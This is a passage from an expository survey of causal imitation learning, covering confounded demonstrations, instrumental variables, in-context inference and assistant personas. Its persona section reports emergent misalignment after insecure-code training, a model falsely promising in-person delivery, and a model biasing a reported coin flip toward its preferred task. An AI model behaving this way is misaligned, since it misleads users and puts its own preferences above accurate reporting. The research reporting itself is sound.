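| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Clone with the compass, always taking the likelier action | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Clone without the compass, always taking the likelier action | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the recorded situations can't repair the clone with the compass, because following the compass best predicts the demonstrator in each individual situation. Asking the demonstrator questions wouldn't help either. There is only one decision, so the imitator meets the same situations as the demonstrator, and the answers would show the same pattern. The distribution-shift view therefore doesn't explain this failure. The loss is small, though, until the weather changes.

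Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in a partly synthetic test based on highway recordings. An imitator that used only the speed of the car ahead reproduced the distribution of the driver's reward almost exactly, with an error of 0.0018. When it also used the braking of a car on the left, the error rose to 0.2937. The unrecorded weather influenced both that car's braking and the reward.

### Longer tasks

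Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent small errors from accumulating. Tagor and colleagues tested this on four simulated mazes, two with the ant and two with a humanoid robot. The humanoid's imitator lacked its true velocity and had a vibration sensor that ground tremors disturbed. The team compared four learning methods, each with and without the misleading sensor, and changed the wind or tremors after training. Causal behavioural cloning is ordinary cloning from the inputs that the criterion selects.

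The two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, use the same inputs but also train in the simulator for up to two million steps. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every recorded step of the demonstrator and 0 for every step of the imitator, then learns which actions lead to the most long-run reward. This encourages the imitator to return to the demonstrator's path after a mistake. Causal IQ-Learn instead learns a long-run value for each action, so that the rewards these values imply would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The table gives success rates as percentages.

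| Method | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal behavioural cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Best method with the misleading sensor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

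Causal cloning's performance relative to the demonstrator fell from 88.9% in the first maze to 71.2% in the second and 30.8% in the third, as successful runs grew from about 300 steps to 700 and then to over 1,000. The robot also changed between the second and third mazes, so run length can't account for all of the last drop.

Tagor and colleagues report that the new methods reach 90% of the demonstrator's success rate on average. This holds if success rates are averaged over the four mazes before they are compared, which gives 91% for Causal SQIL and 90% for Causal IQ-Learn. Comparing them maze by maze and giving each maze equal weight yields 93% and 75%. The large humanoid maze distorts any average because the demonstrator succeeded only 7% of the time and the imitators had only 100 test episodes.

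The maze results are better evidence for the value of a correct diagram than for the theory. The researchers designed the environments, corrupted the compass sensor and gave the causal methods a diagram under which it should be ignored. Anyone who knew the compass was unreliable could have removed it without the theory. Tagor and colleagues also acknowledge that the criterion isn't fully satisfied here, because the missing heading affects both the demonstrator's actions and the outcome. The inputs the criterion selects are therefore a sensible approximation and aren't guaranteed to suffice.

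Before the wind changed, imitators with the compass did about as well as those without it, so testing under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem. Whether the compass helps or hurts also depends on how badly the wind disturbs it. In the medium ant maze, with the disturbance at 15% of its full strength, GAIL succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. At 50%, it succeeded 40.0% of the time with the compass and 83.4% without it.

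### The sliding window

In an episode of 2,000 steps, the exact criterion involves thousands of variables, and the number of inputs it selects can grow with every step. The calculation took over four hours. Tagor and colleagues solve the problem for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and apply the result throughout the episode, so the imitator always uses the same inputs from the last k steps. This takes a few seconds. They used k = 10 for the ant and k = 2 for the humanoid.

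They prove that the shortcut gives valid inputs if the causal structure is the same at every step and influences reach back no more than k steps. Short arrows alone don't guarantee the second condition. In their counterexample, every arrow spans a single step, but hidden common causes link neighbouring steps into a chain, so the imitator has to take account of an action two steps back, which a one-step window misses.

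The limit on influences is reasonable for gusts of wind, but not for a hidden variable that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as which road is open or which arm of a bandit pays best. Such a variable links every step to every other. Tagor and colleagues list persistent hidden goals and other agents' intentions among the cases their assumption excludes. So the fast version of the method doesn't cover the hidden variables that produce self-delusion.

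### Bounds when exact imitation is impossible

When the recordings don't determine what an action is worth, they still limit it. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a fresh hidden disturbance occurs at each step. Suppose the demonstrator takes action x in state s with probability P(x | s) and then earns r on average. In all the other cases, nobody knows what x would have earned. Its true average reward R therefore satisfies

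r P(x | s) ≤ R ≤ r P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s).

If the demonstrator chose x 60% of the time and earned 0.8, then x is worth between 0.48 and 0.88 to someone who lacks the demonstrator's information. Similar bounds apply to the probability of each next state.

Ruan and colleagues use these bounds to prove that if hidden disturbances affect the action, the reward and the next state, there is always a world compatible with the recordings in which every policy does worse than the demonstrator. For example, suppose the demonstrator makes a single choice between two actions, picking each half the time and getting an average reward of 0.8 from each. In the worst compatible world, each action gives the imitator an average reward of only 0.4, so no mixture of them reaches 0.8. In 1,000 small random problems, imitators consistently did worse than the demonstrator.

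The prospects are better if the disturbances confound only the reward or only the next state. When only the reward is confounded, Ruan and colleagues modify GAIL to count only the part of each action's reward that the recordings guarantee. When only the next state is confounded, they train the imitator against the least favourable next states that the bounds allow. Each method guarantees the demonstrator's performance only if the worst-case gap it calculates is zero or less. With a confounded reward, the gap normally can't be that small in a one-step problem, so the imitator has to make up the loss by reaching rewarding states more often than the demonstrator did. The modified methods beat GAIL and plain cloning on a simulated driving task and on a treatment task based on intensive-care records. They require less knowledge than drawing a full diagram does, but the user still has to know whether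 the hidden variables affect the reward or the next state.

### Where the diagram would come from

Kumor and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that the imitator supply the causal structure of its environment. Tagor and colleagues add that a missing arrow, for example from a confounder to the action, can lead to choosing the wrong inputs. They also say that learning the diagram from data remains an open problem. Recordings can rule out some diagrams, since each diagram implies that certain recorded variables are independent. But the arrow that matters may be impossible to test with any recording, as in the highway example.

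Applying a causal diagram to web text first requires a definition of the reward. If the aim is only to write something that a person might have written, a model that uses all the preceding text succeeds, as with the tea drinkers. If the reward depends on a fact that the writer knew, imitation fails unless the earlier text supplies that fact. But no single diagram covers millions of writers who knew different things and wrote for different purposes. A cautious developer could draw an arrow wherever one might exist, but then imitation can almost never be guaranteed. That result gives the developer little guidance on how large the loss will be or which text to leave out.

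Pooled robot logs are a more promising case because the people who collected them know a good deal about the causes, such as the fact that each laboratory chose both its surroundings and its tasks. They may also know the rule for keeping or discarding recordings, which belongs in the diagram too. But the criterion selects among named variables, and a camera supplies pixels. In the ant mazes, the imitator had 35 separate measurements, so leaving out the compass was easy. Leaving out a laboratory's surroundings would first require separating them from the objects the robot must handle. De Haan and colleagues' search over input masks also needs separate factors, though it uses trial episodes or questions to the demonstrator instead of a diagram.

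Other methods for confounded recordings replace the diagram with other assumptions. Shao and colleagues, for example, use earlier parts of each recording to filter out the confounding noise, which requires that the noise last only a limited time. Vuorio and colleagues try to infer the hidden context itself.

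## The view that context reveals which agent to imitate

A sequence model may infer the hidden context without any special method, because doing so improves its predictions. If so, a mixture of agents in the training data is useful. A model that has learned to imitate many different people can imitate the right one once the context shows who that is, and less about that person should remain hidden as the context grows.

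### Language models as models of authors

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes infers, at least roughly, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferences shape what it writes next.

Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and states ten propositions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author of the third kind. The network's internal state after five propositions revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. The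 network had learned to continue each article as its author would, even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself.

A language model doesn't start out imitating any particular author. Andreas points out that each word it samples adds information about the author. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it should continue as an author who believes this. Settling on such an author is as harmless as settling on one who prefers tea to coffee, since the author's belief has no effect on rutabagas.

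### How the posterior sharpens

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, apply the idea to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the language model GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Here θ is a concept that ties a document together, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The model's prediction averages over concepts, as in the pooled-model formula. After n examples, the evidence for a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is

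P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) = exp(n × rₙ(θ)),

where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ(θ) approaches a negative number for every wrong concept, their weights shrink exponentially.

Suppose the right concept accounts for one document in 1,000, and each example is three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. After n examples, the odds in favor of the right concept are 3ⁿ to 999, so its probability is 20% after five examples, 69% after seven and 98% after ten.

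Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess becomes optimal with enough examples if the concepts are sufficiently distinguishable. The evidence in each example must outweigh the distortion from stringing together unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in ordinary documents. They tested the theory on artificial text generated from five concepts and found that accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a similar Bayesian account for large language models.

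### When context removes the confounding

If the context makes the value of Θ nearly certain before the model acts, the model can do little harm by treating its own actions as evidence about Θ. Ortega and colleagues concede this for rich observations. Suppose the context has raised the odds of the true value to 1,000 to 1. If the model then wrongly counts one of its actions as 9 to 1 evidence against that value, the odds are still about 111 to 1 in its favor.

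Confounding is also absent when Θ concerns only style, taste or values. The encyclopedia is an example, so its results don't show how a model handles facts that the authors had observed but the model had not.

In the third case, the demonstrators didn't know Θ either. If they based every action on the recorded history alone, their actions provide no evidence about θ, just like the model's own actions in counterfactual teaching. Conditioning and intervention therefore give the same result, and an imitator can learn from recordings how an uninformed agent finds things out.

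### Imitating agents that find things out

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this on a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every episode. The demonstrator first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as maximising E, and used its findings to choose which variable to set. The imitator learned by behavioural cloning.

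In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The imitator ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones significantly better than they matched those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. It had to experiment for itself during the test, since observation alone wasn't enough.

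Lampinen and colleagues also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only on next-word prediction, a verbal task in which colour, shape or texture determined the reward. After four worked examples, the model could experiment to find the right property, even one that had never determined the reward in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. They stress that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners and expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

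Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, imitated an entire learning process:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning program on many separate tasks, and save everything it does from its first clumsy attempts to its last.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history, which must span several episodes.
3. Let the transformer act on a new task. Its own actions and rewards fill its history, while its weights stay fixed.

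The demonstrator improves during each recording, so the transformer has to predict the improvement as well. In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid, with only rewards to guide it. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer learned to solve the test combinations almost optimally, although most of them were not in the training data.

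Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer only on recordings of fully trained experts. It failed to explore and learn in most settings. When they filled its history with a half-trained agent's behaviour, it improved slightly and then levelled off, while the transformer that had imitated learners kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

The finished experts resemble the drivers who had heard the traffic news, because the experts had learned where their goal was before the recording began. Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of learning progress in the data. The comparison doesn't distinguish that explanation from self-delusion, since the experts' recordings both lack examples of searching and make every action look informed.

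Even the learners' histories contain some hidden knowledge. On the grid tasks, the researchers trained 100 copies of the agent together but saved each copy's history separately, so a copy could benefit from discoveries missing from its own history. The transformer's context also held only a few episodes at a time, so a learner that had found the goal earlier would look like an agent that had always known it. The method still worked, presumably because rewards soon revealed the goal.

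More recent work identifies limits of this approach. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes inconsistent or poor decisions in complex environments where distant context is critical. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the distribution of histories the critical design choice. It warns that histories from noisy policies may be closer to real use but can make it unclear what the model should learn.

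### Outplaying the demonstrators

Pooling can also produce an imitator better than all its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the board positions.

Whether a model outplayed its demonstrators depended on the temperature τ, which controls how random its choices are. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near τ = 0 the model almost always takes the most likely action. At τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players.

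Zhang, Zhu and colleagues study a setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to act in every situation. They prove that the imitator can outperform the best demonstrator there only at low temperature. At τ = 1, its average reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. Near τ = 0, it in effect picks the action most common among the demonstrators.

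The vote removes independent errors but strengthens shared ones. Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in some position. That move wins the vote if the other 60% split equally among six different blunders, but loses if they all make the same blunder.

| Temperature | Best move chosen, six different blunders | Best move chosen, one shared trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
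| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The chess results fit this explanation. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. The researchers suspect that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they measured less variety in its training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise argues that this kind of improvement requires uncorrelated errors. It adds that a model can combine the knowledge of specialists if they mostly keep to their own subjects.

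Selecting the right agent can produce a correct answer even when an error is too widespread for voting to correct it. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, larger models were more likely to be wrong than smaller ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, although it contained no information about the questions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to below 20%.

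Chess avoids most confounding because both players see the whole board, so the hidden variables are mainly skill and taste. When demonstrators have hidden information, low temperature can make self-delusion more harmful. In the example of the two roads, a pooled model that always takes the likelier action repeats its first choice regardless of the signal, which lowers the accuracy of its second choice from 54% to 50%. For an imitator that discounts its own first choice, always taking the likelier action means following the signal, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%.

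### Where an assistant's character comes from

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through post-training, which includes training on conversations between a user and an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona is the set of lasting traits that a model infers from a speaker's text and maintains when continuing it.

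Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from surprising effects of narrow training. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, but not when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about its author, who is probably malicious if they inserted security flaws unasked but is following instructions if the user requested them.

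Other evidence comes from the models' internal states. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls this broad misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions representing personality traits form early in pretraining, and that directions extracted at that stage can still steer the model after post-training.

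The strictest version of the theory treats post-training as conditioning, in which each training example raises the weight of characters who would have produced it. Marks and colleagues consider this too strong. If post-training changed only the Assistant's character, it shouldn't change how the model predicts a coin flip reported by the user. In one of their tests, a text described a coin flip that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a task it liked or one it disliked, and the model had to write the user's report of the result. It gave the result that led to the preferred task a probability of 88%, and the other 1%. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training typically gave each result about 50%.

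A persona learned from human writing can also carry over facts that were true of the writers. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. Marks and colleagues think the model was simulating the Assistant as a literal human. In imitation learning terms, the demonstrators' identity correlated with having a body, and the imitator copied both.

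In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put the desired persona into the pretraining text. They used another model to add short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written constitution and followed a special marker that showed the change of speaker. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with these comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or not at all, and then gave them all the same post-training.

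The models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution best. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, they avoided risky choices more often than the models that saw the comments late, by about 19 percentage points. The advantage was only about 4 points for models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on less text. The models that saw the comments late were as good or better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

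To test whether the persona carried over from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. Models that had seen the comments from the start still cited those articles at 21% of their usual rate. Models trained without the comments never cited them, but they had also never encountered those articles. The carry-over was fragile in some respects. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models and raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to 20–60%. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data largely reversed both effects.

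Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects the persona but cannot install values absent from pretraining. Their results support the narrower claim that, in models of this size, early exposure to the same comments changes values more than late exposure does. They did not test post-training by reinforcement learning.

Their method also happens to avoid hidden confounders in the added text. The model that wrote the comments saw only the constitution, fixed instructions and the part of the document before the comment. It therefore lacked the private information that ordinary authors usually have about a document and that an imitator can't see.

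### A fact that nobody wrote down

The hardest case for this view is a fact that the demonstrators knew but never recorded. For example, engineers in an archive of repair chats might have seen the customer's machine through a camera, while the transcripts omit the picture. Suppose a failed pump and a blocked valve are equally common, and customers describe them in the same words. Each sentence from the customer is equally likely under either fault, so the probability of a failed pump stays at 1/2 however long the customer writes.

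Xie and colleagues show that confusing two concepts does little harm to text prediction if the concepts produce nearly the same text. Here, however, the same text comes before two different faults, and the wrong repair leaves the machine broken.

Identifying the agent can even make the model's error worse. Suppose the context gives a probability q that the writer is an engineer with a camera, who names the right fault 95% of the time. Otherwise the writer is guessing. If the model itself happens to recommend a new pump and then treats this as the writer's advice, its probability that the pump has failed becomes

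0.95q + 0.5(1 − q).

The correct value is still 0.5, but the model arrives at 0.59 with q = 0.2 and at 0.95 with q = 1. Matching the expert more closely makes the model more confident, even though it still hasn't seen what the expert saw.

Explanations help only in some cases. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on examples in which the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the behaviour alone could not show which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and explanations about colour or texture worked the same way. Those explanations conveyed a rule that held in every episode, whereas the fault changes with every customer. Even if the engineers had written down what they saw, a model without a camera would have to make up that description for a new customer.

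The best reply is that the archive may also include engineers who had no camera and had to ask questions. If the context shows that the writer cannot see the machine, the model can imitate those engineers by asking questions. This works only if the training data includes agents with the model's own limitations and the context selects agents by what they could observe. Prompting the model for an expert's answer may work against this, since the most accurate advice in the archive comes from the engineers who had the camera.

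## Whether recorded demonstrations suffice without a known causal diagram

Recorded demonstrations alone can't show whether cloning is safe, because informed and uninformed players can leave identical records, as in the example of the prize and the frog. Someone who also knows the causal diagram can check using the π-backdoor criterion. Several methods replace the diagram with narrower causal knowledge, such as how long a disturbance lasts or that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout an episode.

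### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, affects a cause but is unrelated to the hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a naive learner may conclude that raising prices sells more tickets. Fuel costs change ticket prices, but they don't change how many people want to fly. Comparing ticket sales when fuel is expensive and when it is cheap therefore shows how passengers respond to ticket prices.

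An instrument can also recover what a demonstrator intended. Suppose a drone starts a distance z to the right of its course and a gust u pushes it further, so its position is s = z + u. The pilot steers back by the full distance, but the gust also disturbs the recorded action:

a = −s + u.

Let z and u be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression of a on s gives the slope

E[sa] / E[s²] = (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5,

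so a clone steers back only half the distance. When the drone is far to the right, a gust has usually helped to push it there, and the same gust has pushed the recorded action to the right as well. The instrument z gives the pilot's true slope:

E[za] / E[zs] = −1 / 1 = −1.

This works because z influences s, is independent of u, and affects a only through s.

The error makes the clone fly worse than the pilot. Suppose each unit of steering moves the drone by one unit, and the gust disturbs a clone's steering as it did the pilot's. After one correction, the mean squared distance from the course is 1 with the pilot's rule and 2.5 with the clone's. A clone that also receives z as input can predict the recorded action perfectly, since a = −z, but it flies even worse, with a mean squared distance of 4.

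All this assumes that u affected the action by accident. Suppose instead that the pilot knows each gust will soon reverse, and so deliberately steers back only by z. The recordings are identical, but an imitator that sees only the position should now steer back half the distance, as the clone does. Once the gust has reversed, the mean squared distance is 0.5 for the clone and 1 for the policy learned from the instrument. *What Would the Expert do(·)?* (Swamy, 2021) discusses which types of confounding favour instruments and which favour ordinary cloning.

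### Past states as instruments

Recordings rarely contain a randomised starting distance for every action. In their work on temporally correlated noise, Swamy and colleagues use the previous state instead. In their model, the gust uₜ₋₁ disturbs the actions at steps t − 1 and t. The state sₜ₋₁ came before that gust but still influences sₜ, so the pilot's policy π satisfies

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0.

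This is a conditional moment restriction. The policy's individual errors can be large, because they include the effect of the wind, but they must average to zero over all time steps that follow the same previous state.

ResiduIL, one of their two algorithms, needs only recordings. It trains the policy against a critic that predicts the policy's error from the previous state. In the drone example, with z as the previous state, the clone's error is −0.5z + 0.5u, and the critic can predict the part that depends on z. The error of the pilot's rule is just u, which the critic can't predict, so a policy that matches this rule needs no further correction.

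The other algorithm, DoubIL, uses a simulator. It first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone from each recorded state to generate a new next state. It then trains a second policy to produce the recorded next action from the generated state, whose noise is unrelated to that action. As printed, the algorithm fits each action to a single generated state. In the drone example this gives −0.5 again, because the new gust adds noise to the input. Recovering −1 requires averaging the policy's outputs over many states generated from the same starting point before comparing them with the recorded action.

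Both algorithms came closer than cloning to the demonstrator's intended actions in a simulated moon landing and on two simulated robots. With enough data, both nearly matched the demonstrator's reward on the robots. Swamy and colleagues also derive a test for correlated noise. At each state, the difference between the clone's action and the instrument-based policy's action equals the average disturbance, E[u | s], which is 0.5s in the drone example. A large difference suggests confounding if the instrument is valid.

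Longer disturbances make the problem harder. If a gust lasts ten steps, the instrument has to be a state from before the gust, which may be only weakly correlated with the present state. Both averages in the ratio E[za] / E[zs] are then close to zero, and a small sampling error can greatly change the result.

### What the demonstrator could and could not see

Shao and colleagues allow for both versions of the drone story at once. Let cₜ be context that the demonstrator sees but the recording omits, and let eₜ be noise that nobody sees. The recorded action is

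aₜ = π_E(sₜ, cₜ) + eₜ,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The imitator should use the history hₜ to guess the context but should not reproduce the noise. Its target is therefore the average intended action given the history:

π(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, cₜ) | hₜ].

Cloning learns this plus E[eₜ | hₜ], an error that comes from the noise's influence on the history. To remove the error, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the action, averages zero, and is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to step t − k can then serve as the instrument:

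E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The DML-IL algorithm uses double machine learning, which limits the effect of errors in one stage of estimation on the next. It needs no simulator or further contact with the demonstrator.

1. Train a model on the recordings to generate the next k steps from an earlier history.
2. Generate new continuations from each earlier history.
3. Train the policy on these continuations so that its errors average to zero for each earlier history.

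The printed pseudocode for the last step compares single generated actions and histories, so, like DoubIL, it needs an average to satisfy the restriction.

Shao and colleagues prove the following bound on the total imitation gap over T steps:

gap ≤ T² (c ε ν + 2δ).

Here ε is the remaining error in the moment restriction, and ν measures how large the policy error can be when ε is small. ν grows as the noise lasts longer and the instrument weakens. The constant c (unrelated to the context cₜ) measures how much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of the noisy one. The last term, δ, limits how far the true context can be from what can be inferred about it from the history. Unlimited data can reduce ε to zero but not δ. In an episode of 500 steps, the length used in the experiments, δ has to be around 0.001 or less for the bound to be informative.

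Experiments tested DML-IL on ticket pricing and three simulated robots, using 40 recordings of 500 steps for each task. The robots had to run at a changing target speed known only to the demonstrator. DML-IL earned more reward than the other imitation methods on every task. In ticket pricing, behavior cloning did about as badly as random actions, and adding the history as input did not help. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season, so it earned less than DML-IL. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's advantage over ResiduIL nearly disappeared, because a history that ended 20 steps ago revealed little about the current season.

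The formula for the target contradicts Shao and colleagues' claim that solving their general problem also solves the earlier ones, including self-delusion. The formula averages over contexts using histories that the demonstrator produced, so past actions still count as evidence about the context. Without noise, the target is the same as ordinary cloning from the history, which latches in the five-armed bandit. The experiments largely avoided this problem because the state kept revealing the context. For the robots, the researchers rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the imitator could infer the speed. DML-IL therefore corrects for noise that neither the demonstrator nor the imitator sees, but it handles privileged information only where the history soon reveals it.

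### How long the noise lasts

The user of DML-IL also has to supply k. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the wrong value when the noise lasted ten steps. The rewards below are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator without noise.

| Assumed duration k | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
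| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Slightly underestimating k did little harm on the robot but more in ticket pricing. Overestimating k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Shao and colleagues say that the correct k generally cannot be determined from data, so it has to come from knowledge of the task.

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It first shows that the algorithms of Swamy and colleagues perform much worse when each disturbance affects three successive actions instead of two. It then proposes a way to find a valid instrument in the recordings. For each past state, starting with the most recent, the method fits a policy whose errors average to zero given that state. It then tests whether the errors are fully independent of the state, since their spread or shape might still depend on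 it. The method uses the first state that passes this test as the instrument.

The paper proves that this test can't work in a linear system where all the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). There, uncorrelated variables are independent, so invalid instruments also pass. If some of the noise is non-Gaussian, the test can detect an invalid instrument. For nonlinear systems, the proof assumes that the errors of a wrong policy always depend on the candidate state, which is close to assuming that the test works. In simulation, the method found the right instrument in over 80% of cases in the moon landing task and about 90% on two robots. These results suggest that data can help to choose k, but only if the assumption about how long the noise lasts is replaced with another assumption about the noise. The paper's model also doesn't include context that only the demonstrator sees.

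### Inferring the context from how the world responds

Instruments remove noise, whereas self-delusion requires a different remedy. Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, infer Θ from the way the environment responds to actions. They assume that Θ stays fixed during an episode, that it affects the environment's dynamics, and that there is no noise of the kind that instruments remove. They identify three settings with different data requirements:

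- **Recordings alone** are enough if each one is very long and keeps returning to every combination of state and action.
- **Recordings and exploration** are enough if an uninformed policy can reach all these combinations and the demonstrations themselves contain enough evidence to identify Θ.
- **Questions to the demonstrator** are necessary otherwise, for example if the demonstrator only visits places where Θ makes no difference. A driver who always crawls along in icy weather might never skid, so the log would not show whether there was ice.

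The argument about the boxes doesn't rule out learning from recordings alone, because each recording there contained a single choice, which always won the prize. A long recording with a fixed Θ shows what happens after actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. The demonstrator in the five-armed bandit, for instance, pulls each inferior arm about ten times in 100 pulls. With enough such recordings, one can estimate the payoffs and the demonstrator's habits for each Θ, then combine these estimates using only the payoffs as evidence about Θ.

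The main algorithm is designed for the second setting:

1. Let an uninformed policy, such as a random one, act in many episodes with different values of Θ.
2. Use these episodes to train two networks together. An inference model turns the history into a belief about Θ, and a dynamics model uses that belief to predict the next state.
3. Apply the inference model to each demonstration, and train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state and the inferred Θ.
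4. Act by Thompson sampling, as in Ortega and Braun's rule, with the inference model supplying the beliefs about Θ.

Only the first step requires interaction beyond ordinary use. The exploring policy must not know Θ, because an inference model trained on demonstrations would learn to infer Θ from the demonstrator's actions, and the self-delusion would return when the imitator acted. Once trained on the exploring policy's data, the inference model can still be applied to the demonstrations, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

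Vuorio and colleagues tested the algorithm on the five-armed bandit of Ortega and colleagues, in episodes of 100 pulls. They drew fresh demonstrations for every training update, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. A network trained by plain cloning closely matched the rule that treats the agent's own actions as evidence, and it did not converge to the demonstrator's behaviour during an episode. A network trained with the new algorithm closely matched the rule that treats those actions as interventions, though it needed the exploration data and more training. This is good evidence that a trained network shows the predicted self-delusion and that the new algorithm corrects it, but only on a very small problem.

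They also prove that the imitator's policy approaches the demonstrator's over time if the responses eventually reveal Θ and the demonstrator pursues the same reward in every environment. The proof does not cover a Θ that affects only the demonstrator's goals or tastes. The method also does not ensure that the imitator learns quickly or avoids irreversible mistakes. For example, a robot acting on a wrong guess might push an object out of reach, and no demonstrator ever had to retrieve one from there.

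Exploration may be impossible with medical records. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use proxy variables, recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden context. Given recorded rewards and proxies that distinguish the possible contexts well enough, their method can estimate the average reward of a policy that doesn't see the context. But it predicts the next state by averaging over contexts with the weights P(context | state, action) from the demonstrator's data. The same weighting produced the false forecast in the box example, so the method corrects the rewards but not the predicted consequences of actions.

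### Inferring the reasoning behind a text

Written text also omits much of what produced it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the writer's unwritten reasoning as a hidden variable Z behind the text X. They do this to learn more from limited text, not to remove confounding, but the approach resembles labelling each demonstration with its inferred Θ.

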